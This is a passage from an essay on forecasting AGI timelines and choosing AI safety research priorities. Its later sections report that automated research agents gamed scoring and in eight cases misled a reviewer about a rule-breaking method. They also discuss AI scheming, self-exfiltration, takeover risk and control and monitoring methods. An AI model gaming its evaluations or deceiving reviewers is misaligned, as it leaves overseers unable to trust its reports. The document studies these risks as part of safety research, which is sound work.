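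The researchers wrote 75 questions from the interviews and had eight superforecasters estimate how much each answer would change their views. They compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites.

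That result was statistically significant (*p* = 0.025), but it depends on unusually hard judgments that eight people made quickly. They were also sceptics about AI risk, so the ranking might differ for people who are worried about it. A question worth nine times as much as another can also still be worth little. The best question from the interviews had 6.3% of the value of knowing the answer about extinction, and the best popular one had 0.28%. The popular questions were also at a disadvantage, because people wrote them out of interest in the events themselves, not to predict extinction.

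The approach takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Two people discussing timelines can use the central idea without all that work by asking each other, "What could plausibly happen in the next year or two that would move you most?"

### Three forecasters and the remote jobs

In 2023, Oliver Habryka moderated a three-hour written dialogue between Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who was then at Epoch AI. He opened by asking when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was four years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

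Habryka wanted a question specific enough that the participants wouldn't misunderstand each other. He thought the question was a poor measure of AI risk, and he expected most people to give later dates for it than for their "timelines", but it was good enough to reveal how the participants' views differed. The question was about what AI *could* do, so they didn't have to forecast how quickly employers would adopt it.

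His other opening question was when humanity would use a thousand times as much energy. Erdil said he was generally sceptical of arguments that lead to such wild conclusions. Kokotajlo thought such scepticism was a poor guide to the truth and didn't know how to resolve their disagreement, so they focused on jobs instead.

Several assumptions separated the three:

- **How long cheap scaling would last.** Companies could still increase computing power quickly by spending more, but within a few years they would need new chip factories. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI could do the remote jobs before then, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. To get from 25% to 50%, she would need evidence only three times as likely if he was right as if he was wrong. She remarked that it is hard to argue about such a small amount of evidence.
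- **Whether to trust the model.** Cotra and Kokotajlo both relied on models that predict AI progress from computing power. Erdil gave a 50% chance that Tom Davidson's version captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of it, he would have more or less agreed with Cotra. If it was wrong, he saw no clear route to AGI.
- **How to allow for delays.** Kokotajlo added about three years for unexpected problems, whereas Erdil would multiply the whole estimate. Doubling a four-year forecast adds only one year more than Kokotajlo's method does, but doubling a 20-year forecast adds 17 years more. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend.
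- **Whether AI must learn new things as flexibly as people.** Neither Cotra nor Erdil expected this soon. Erdil thought the lack of it would keep AI from replacing people in much of the economy, but Cotra thought that AI trained directly on research engineering could speed up AI development without it.

The last of these produced a crux. Cotra asked Erdil to imagine an AI trained on other kinds of video game that became decent at a first-person shooter, a kind it had never seen, after about an hour of play. He said that seeing this in 2025 would move him substantially towards her view.

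Kokotajlo also outlined a future in which superintelligent AI arrives in late 2026, and at every stage each of them estimated the chance of AGI by 2027.

| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A company releases a better model that can use a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Trained as an agent, it becomes a popular assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
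| A bigger model plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| AI roughly doubles researchers' productivity at top companies | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does "basically all the work" of research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Kokotajlo and Erdil start 44 points apart and are 60 points apart by the fifth row. Both would have become more confident that AGI would arrive by 2027, but Kokotajlo's confidence would have risen much more. Evidence that moves everyone in the same direction can still widen a disagreement.

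Cotra asked Erdil why his forecast jumped from 30% to 95% in the last row, and learned that he had taken "all the work" to mean running the whole company. If AI did only the research, he might not change his forecast at all. Without her question, they would have thought they had found an excellent crux, even though they understood it differently.

Later comments under the dialogue show what did change their minds. In Erdil's median scenario, AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and single AI companies would earn $30 billion a year in about ten. By the time he commented, AI's mathematical ability and revenue were growing two to three times as fast as he had expected. But he cut his median for the remote jobs by only 10 years, from 40 to 30, because AI's ability to stay coherent and act independently over long tasks had improved at about the rate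 he expected. Cotra shortened her timelines more, mainly because AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks lasting a few hours.

### When people agree about the next few years

Two camps can disagree greatly about the distant future without disagreeing strongly about the near future, even if they assume they do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) report in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that people from both sides attended a two-day workshop in July 2025, where they tried and failed to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed.

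In their joint essay, both sides agree that AI will probably saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also agree that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029, and that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything as well as top humans, will probably not arrive before then. So neither side could win the argument by pointing to a new benchmark record.

The *AI 2027* side and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about what happens once AI automates AI research. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side expects AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will need feedback from real-world use, which limits how fast it can improve. A guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, discusses why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. But they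 have said they are more likely to be wrong about AI in general if such self-improvement happens. That is nearly a crux, though someone would have to define how much self-improvement counts.

A workshop held now might do better, because the AI Futures Project's earlier dates from November 2026 no longer fit comfortably with the joint statement. The two sides may now have a disagreement they can settle within about a year.

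### Collecting and combining forecasts

Everyone should privately write down a forecast before the discussion starts, because later speakers may adjust their answers to fit earlier ones. When Kokotajlo asked for numbers on his scenario, Cotra said she would wait for Erdil to answer first because she found the stages ambiguous. That was a good reason, but nobody can now tell whether his numbers affected hers. Private first forecasts can also show how little a debate changed people's forecasts, as in the institute's tournament.

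The Delphi method extends this over several rounds. People forecast privately, an organiser shows the group all the numbers and reasons without names, and everyone revises privately. Hiding the names makes it easier to disagree with someone senior. In the tournament and the adversarial collaboration, people also forecast again after exchanging reasons, though both included open debate. Their results suggest that extra rounds won't produce agreement about distant events. But a second round can still reveal misunderstandings, such as the one behind Erdil's 95%.

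If a group needs a single number, combining forecasts usually works better than picking one person's. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* reports an experiment in which 223 people at the University of Auckland forecast a study's results. The median person's first forecasts had an average squared error of 0.28, while the combined first forecasts of those with access to ChatGPT had an error of 0.13. The tournament's median forecast also beat individual ones. But these results come from questions that could be scored soon afterwards, and they don't show which way of combining forecasts is best for AGI.

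The median is the simplest method. Another is the geometric mean of the odds, found by averaging everyone's log-odds and converting the result back into a probability. For the starting forecasts in the dialogue (50%, 20% and 6%), both methods give 20%. If Erdil had said 0.1% instead of 6%, the median would still be 20%, but the geometric mean would give 6%. The lower result makes sense if he has strong evidence that the others lack. But the geometric mean also lets one overconfident person decide the group's answer, and a forecast of exactly zero would force the result to zero, so the median is the safer default for a small group.

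Neither average is much use when forecasts are very far apart. In the adversarial collaboration, the two sides' final medians were 20% and 0.12%. Their ordinary average is 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to 1.7%, but neither describes what a typical participant on either side believed. The group should always keep the individual forecasts.

### A two-hour session

This agenda suits two to four people and a moderator. It borrows from a plan that Kokotajlo posted under the dialogue. In that plan, each person writes a story of the future they consider typical, with dates for the events. He and others have since tried this several times, and participants found writing the story more valuable than the discussion afterwards. The moderator should draft the main question beforehand, using the checklist in the section on defining AGI.

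1. **Agree on the question (10 minutes).** Each person says what would count as a yes, and the group fixes any difference in wording.
2. **Forecast privately (10 minutes).** Everyone writes a probability and their main reason. The moderator reveals all the answers at once.
3. **Write a typical future (20 minutes).** Each person lists four or five dated events that lead to the milestone, or explains what holds it up.
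4. **Swap and summarise (15 minutes).** Each person explains someone else's view until that person accepts the summary.
5. **Choose two cruxes (20 minutes).** These should resolve within a year or so and have at least a 10% chance of going either way. The group writes a rule for settling each one.
6. **Put numbers on them (15 minutes).** For each crux, everyone privately writes its probability and their forecast for the main question under each answer. The moderator checks that the numbers are coherent and works out how the gap would change.
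7. **Discuss the biggest difference (15 minutes).** The numbers show whether to talk about how likely the crux is or what it would mean.
8. **Forecast privately again (10 minutes).** Anyone who has moved writes down why.
9. **Set a date to check the results (5 minutes).** One person agrees to do it.

The written record can fit on a page. Ana and Ben's might read:

Ana and Ben are forecasting whether any company will have an AI system that can do all the work of its AI researchers by 31 December 2029, if nobody deliberately slows development. They have attached full rules for the question. Ana's first forecast was 60% and Ben's was 10%. Their crux is whether an independent study published by 30 June 2027 will estimate that a leading AI company is improving its models at least three times as fast as in 2024–2025. Ana thought this finding was 50% likely, and her forecast would be 90% with it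 and 30% without it. Ben thought it was 10% likely, and his forecast would be 55% with it and 5% without it. They found no second crux that would move them both. Ben hadn't known that METR's estimate for Anthropic was already about twofold, so he raised his chance of a threefold finding to 20%, which raised his final forecast to 15%. Ana stayed at 60%. They have not resolved whether faster progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to choosing research directions. Ben will check the crux on 1 July 2027, and they expect their forecasts to be 35 points apart if the answer is yes and 25 if it is no.

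## How should timeline beliefs change research priorities?

Someone deciding what to work on should weigh each timeline by how likely it is and by how much their work would help if that timeline turned out to be the true one. The second quantity is the work's leverage. For any project,

expected value = Σ (probability of a timeline × leverage if it is the true one)

Two people with identical forecasts can therefore be right to choose different work. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, an experienced engineer who can start tomorrow has a lot of influence, but a first-year student has very little.

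### A quick project or a slow agenda?

Suppose a researcher has to choose between two projects. The quick one would improve a program that watches AI agents for bad behaviour, and companies could use it within a year. The slow one would develop a theory of what it means for an AI to have a goal, and might take fifteen years.

| Timeline | Quick project | Slow agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 0.5 |
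| Medium | 3 | 5 |
| Long | 2 | 8 |

If the researcher gives the three timelines probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the quick project has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.3, nearly the same as the slow agenda's 3.35. If the researcher planned only for the most likely timeline, the quick project would look far better, at 4 against 0.5. With probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the quick project is worth more, at 3.6 against 2.15.

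The researcher can also work out how likely the short timeline must be for the quick project to be the best choice. If the remaining probability stays split three to two between the medium and long timelines, the short timeline must be more than 51% likely. Arguing about whether it is 20% or 40% likely wouldn't change the decision.

Some people prefer the option they would regret least. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview, lists this among 14 common mistakes. In the example, the most someone can lose by making the wrong choice is 3.5 units with the slow agenda, if timelines are short, and 6 with the quick project, if they are long. Minimising the worst regret therefore favours the slow agenda, even though its expected value is lower for someone who is 70% sure that timelines are short.

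### Do short timelines deserve extra weight?

Many people who work on AI risk think they should focus on short timelines more than the probabilities alone would justify. If powerful AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, and governments and other funders will have had little time to act, so each person's contribution matters more. The risk that AI takes control from humanity is also probably higher, so there is more of it to reduce. Short timelines are also easier to plan for, because the world will still look like today's.

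Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) replies that this leaves out several advantages of having more time. It compares worlds in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the later two, people concerned about AI have longer to raise money, train researchers and work out what to do. Forethought says the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, eight more years would make it two to six times as large.

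Forethought also separates two ways to improve the long-run future:

- preventing an AI takeover, which is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover;
- making a future without a takeover better, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, which is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

Suppose humanity has a 70% chance of avoiding takeover if timelines are short and a 90% chance if they are long. A project that would make a takeover-free future 10 units better then has an expected value of 7 units if timelines are short and 9 if they are long. The higher risk in short timelines makes preventing takeover more urgent, but it makes this kind of project less valuable because a takeover is more likely to prevent its benefits.

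For work on preventing takeover, the comparison depends on how good the future would be if the work succeeded. Two of the note's contributors, Mia and Will, estimated this by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group takes all the power, that no other catastrophe happens, that people with good enough values have influence, and that society then cooperates and doesn't lock in bad ideas.

| Automated AI research by the end of | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
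|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Mia's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but this doesn't change the order. Will's numbers are far lower than Mia's, mainly because he is more pessimistic about values, but they both rank 2035 highest. They thought a rapid transition in 2027 would make an extreme concentration of power more likely, and that by 2045 authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence.

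By these estimates, someone trying to prevent takeover has more leverage in the 2027 world only if they can reduce the risk there by at least 29% more (Mia) or 54% more (Will) than in the 2035 world. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this condition, but funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. It tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future in other ways plan for 2045.

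The comparison also has to account for how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one would need to be able to reduce risk 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in the 2027 scenario to justify prioritizing it.

The estimates are too rough to settle much. Mia and Will say they could easily have ranked the short timeline highest if they had done the exercise on another day. But the note shows that "short timelines have more leverage" isn't a general rule. The claim is probably true for people with relevant skills who are working on takeover risk now, and much less clear for everyone else.

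### Can AI finish what people start?

The slow agenda was worth only 0.5 in a short timeline because people would run out of time to finish it. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues that AIs might finish it instead. Even a very incomplete agenda can guide what a future AI works on. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about which directions are promising. He thinks this matters most for decision theory and for agent foundations, the study of what goals and beliefs are in any reasoning system. Without AI help, people might need decades to make either of them practical.

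Suppose there is a 25% chance that somebody would set AI researchers to work on the slow agenda, and that they would add 4 units to it. The agenda's value in a short timeline then rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5. At 50/30/20 it is now worth 3.85 and clearly beats the quick project's 3.3. At 70/20/10 it is worth 2.85 and still loses to the quick project's 3.6. It would win there only if the 25% chance were instead above about 52%.

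So the argument depends on whether anyone would direct AI to the agenda. Nikola Jurkovic, commenting on the post, pointed out that AI companies' leaders will probably decide what their AI workforce does. If they don't respect a line of research, people's work on it may be wasted. He concluded that researchers should put much more effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help.

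John Wentworth disagreed, because people outside the companies can already use models nearly as good as the best ones for whatever they like. He thought researchers should learn to use AI well and not worry about persuading executives. Another commenter replied that companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could do it. In late 2026, outsiders can still use models fairly close to the best internal ones, as Anthropic's November releases showed. But if progress keeps accelerating, a delay of a few months will leave outsiders further behind.

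A third critic, Charbel-Raphaël, thought short timelines probably reduce the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of ten. In the example, that would cut the agenda's value from 5 under medium timelines to 0.5, where it started. He also warned that a mistaken agenda could lead AI researchers astray, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe they should carry on.

Vladimir_Nesov is right that the value doesn't fall to zero, but the work helps only if it is in a form that somebody else can continue. A theorist who takes the argument seriously should spend less time on polished partial results and more on stating the problem, what would count as a solution and which approaches have failed. Jurkovic adds that it makes sense to delay projects that need a lot of engineering until AI has made engineering easier.

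### Which questions can wait?

The prospect of AI that can do research also gives people a reason to put off some questions. If AI will soon do a hundred times as much work on a question as people can do now, today's work on it will hardly matter, unless somebody needs the answer before then.

If there is a 50% chance of this happening in time, work done today is equally likely to keep its full value or less than 1% of it, so its expected value roughly halves. At a 90% chance, its expected value falls to about a tenth. A researcher's best project is often several times as good as their second best, so even a discount this large won't always change which project they should choose.

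For a whole field, the answer depends on how quickly extra work on a question becomes less useful. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the work adds the same amount. Let *w* be a question's importance, *q* the chance that AI will deal with it in time, and *x* the amount of human work on it. One more hour is worth

*w* × (1 − *q*) / *x*

In the best allocation, an extra hour of work is equally valuable on every question, since otherwise moving an hour from one question to another would help. The amount of work *x* on a question should therefore be proportional to *w* × (1 − *q*), where *w* is the question's importance and *q* is the chance that AI will deal with it in time. If 16 researchers have three equally important questions, and *q* is 0%, 50% and 90%, the best split is 10, 5 and 1.

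So even the question that AI will probably answer deserves some work. If it were ten times as important as the first question, the two should get the same number of people. This calculation leaves out the possibility that AI helps a little, rather than enormously or not at all. It also leaves out the possibility that the worlds where AI doesn't help in time are the most dangerous, in which case human work would matter more than average there.

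How to share out the resources of other galaxies is a good question to postpone, because nobody has to decide it before AI can help. Problems that need time as well as thought are much worse ones to postpone. An AI might take only a day to design an excellent system for detecting engineered viruses, but people would still need years to build it. People also can't leave AI to decide whether they should trust its research.

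### How far has automated alignment research got?

AI can already do some alignment research well when people have defined success in advance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems to fix in small open models. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and obeying harmful requests. It worked like this:

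1. Other agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Each of the five agents proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model checked the code. Agents couldn't use test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.
5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

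The best methods reduced all ten problems, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't been told about and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

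Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't fair. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which must have been lucky. More surprisingly, human guidance didn't help. Thirty runs that began with a person's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This looks like a small example of one AI helping to align its successor. But Sonnet was optimising for that test, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

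The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these cases were harmless, such as resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules.

People had already done an important part of the research by choosing the ten problems and the benchmarks. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, considers this the bottleneck. He expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified work, such as running a defined experiment, within six to 12 months of March 2026. Turning a vague worry about deception into a test that measures the right thing is much harder to automate, because nobody can easily check whether the test captures the worry. He expected AI to make people perhaps twice as good at this by September 2027, but not to replace them. He would therefore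 stop funding people mainly to carry out experiments and put more money into people with good judgement about which questions to ask. METR's experience in November fits this, since its researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warn of an outcome worse than slow progress, in which automated research convinces people that a dangerous model is safe. They argue that this could happen even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards AI for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, it might put a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py",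 which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Correct papers can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers together imply only a 1% chance that a new model is scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, the chance is 30%. A reviewer who is 80% sure of the theory should put the risk at 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%, but one who overlooks the shared assumption will report 1%. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but developers might discover this one only after releasing the model.

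Together, these papers suggest that people should spend less time on work that AI can do and a program can grade, and more on checking research that has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could start now. In one, a team hides errors in a large collection of research papers, and another team uses AI to help find them. In another experiment, non-experts use AI to tackle research problems that have already been solved, but whose answers the AI hasn't seen. This would test which ways of organising and reviewing the work best reproduce the known results.

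### A plan for short timelines

The best-known attempt to say what people should do if there are only two or three years left is Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025). Hobbhahn, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, imagined a company that expects to have an AI as good as its top researchers by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. That is close to what the AI Futures Project now considers likely. Hobbhahn assumed no scientific breakthroughs and no major new laws.

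He thought the company had to do at least two things. It had to stop anyone from stealing the model and stop the model from copying itself out of the company's systems. It also had to ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research was not scheming successfully, because people would rely on that AI to make later ones safe.

The plan's top priorities follow from these goals:

- keep models reasoning in words that people can read and that reflect how the model really reaches its answer, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses;
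- monitor that reasoning and what the models do;
- develop "control" methods, which keep an AI's work safe even if it *is* scheming;
- find out when and why models scheme;
- build evaluations that show whether all this works;
- improve physical security and cybersecurity.

Better alignment training, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and a stronger safety culture come second. Hobbhahn wanted work on the fundamentals to continue, but thought it too risky to depend on in so short a time. He also wondered whether researchers should write a hundred project proposals for AI to carry out later, instead of running many experiments themselves, though he hadn't thought this through.

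The plan is useful because it shows how much is left to do even without any new science. Its weakest assumption is probably that governments will do nothing. One reader sketched an alternative that includes demonstrating dangerous abilities to officials, preparing for emergencies, and having proposals ready in case governments suddenly become much more worried. These steps would take few resources relative to their value if a government decided to act.

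### What is worth starting if there may be decades?

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on when to do different kinds of work, Toby Ord argued that people can't see distant problems clearly, so research on a specific problem done decades early may turn out to be about the wrong thing. He thought it could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. But starting early is better for changing a field's direction, learning skills, recruiting people, and research in which each step has to wait for the one before it.

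At the time, the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI around 2040, so there seemed to be about 25 years to grow the field. With less time left, nearsightedness about the future is a weaker reason to put off research, and growth is a weaker reason to recruit. Suppose a researcher gives up one year of their own work to train two students. The students need two years to become productive, and each then does half as much as the researcher, so it takes three years to make up the lost year. If the deadline is two years away, the training loses a year of research, but if it is nine years away, the training produces a net gain of six years.

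Ord still thinks people working on AI risk neglect slow projects. In 2026, his median date for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he saw a one-in-five chance that the transformation would come sooner, so the risk of being too late reduced the book's expected value by only a fifth. He guessed that if someone's best option before considering timelines would take five to ten years to produce results, it would remain the best about half the time after considering them. The size of the reduction depends on the forecast, so someone who sees a 60% chance of transformation within five years should cut the book's value by 60%.

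He also points out that if AI arrives in 2035, the world will be different by then, perhaps with other leading companies, a stronger Chinese chip industry and an angrier public. Work meant to prepare for that scenario shouldn't assume that the same people will still run OpenAI or the White House.

### Comparing kinds of work

The table is a rough judgement based on these arguments. The dates are for full automation of AI research.

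| Kind of work | By about 2028 | Around 2035 | Around 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready safety techniques, such as monitoring and control | Very valuable, because companies can use them now | Useful, but may need adapting to new kinds of AI | Lower, as others will probably have done it |
| Evaluations | Very valuable for deciding whether to trust the first AI researchers | Valuable if people keep replacing outdated tests | Methods will outlast today's tests |
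| Interpretability | Simple tools can support other evidence | Could become a main safeguard | Could be central, unless AI works very differently by then |
| Theory | Low, unless AI takes it up | High | Very high |
| Governance | Emergency plans and advice to current officials | New laws, agencies and treaties | Political careers and a strong safety field in China |
| Training people | Low, except for short retraining of experts | High | Very high if begun early |

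Work within each category varies a lot. An evaluation that will be saturated in three months is a poor choice even if timelines are short, and a theorist who can explain what would make AI research trustworthy may be doing some of the most urgent work. Governance changes the most from left to right. Forethought gives the example of supporting candidates for state or junior national office, who would need years to reach more powerful positions.

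### When should someone switch?

Some choices are good under every timeline, such as securing models against theft or learning to supervise AI agents. But a project that is good under every timeline isn't necessarily the best one. In the earlier example, a third project worth 2.5 units in all three timelines would never be a disaster, but with the timelines weighted 50/30/20, it would be worth less on average than either of the other two.

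A field can protect itself better by dividing its people between the two projects. Suppose the first half of the effort on either project produces two thirds of its value, because the easiest gains come first. At 50/30/20, an even split gives ⅔ × (3.3 + 3.35) = 4.4 units, compared with 3.35 if everyone works on the slow agenda. Even at 70/20/10, the split gives 3.8, compared with 3.6 if everyone works on the quick project. A researcher who can't do both well should usually specialise, and choose partly based on what others are neglecting.

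People who are already working on a project should compare the work that remains, not the whole project, with the alternatives. Suppose a project is worth nothing until it is complete, and the slow agenda is half finished. The remaining half of the effort then produces the full 2.15 units at 70/20/10. That is 4.3 units per full project's effort, so finishing is better than switching to the quick project at 3.6. A doctoral student with a year to go may be right to stay even if they wouldn't start the same doctorate today. But if the easiest gains came first, as in the previous example, finishing the agenda would add only about 0.7 units, and switching would be better.

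Researchers who switch fields also lose time, contacts and expertise, and forecasts can move back, as the AI Futures Project's did in 2026. Someone who had switched each time the forecast changed would have gone through these losses twice and ended up back in their original field.

It therefore helps to decide in advance what evidence would justify switching projects. Suppose the researcher in the example gives the short timeline a 40% chance, below the 51% needed to favor the quick project. Evidence three times as likely under a short timeline as under a long one would raise this to 67% and justify a switch, but evidence only 1.3 times as likely would raise it to 46%, which is still too low. Most new models and benchmark records are probably of the weaker kind, because people with longer timelines expected many of them too.

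Some signals would change the leverage of research more than they would change expected dates. If AI began to produce evaluations that experienced researchers chose to use, people could let it do much of the work of defining problems. Africa thinks a better way to check claims about alignment would have the largest effect of this kind, and that such a method could arrive suddenly. If companies stopped letting outsiders use their best models, independent theorists would have less chance of getting AI to finish their work and more reason to join a company or win its leaders' trust. If automated researchers began hiding serious errors that reviewers missed, people should take back some of the work they had handed over.
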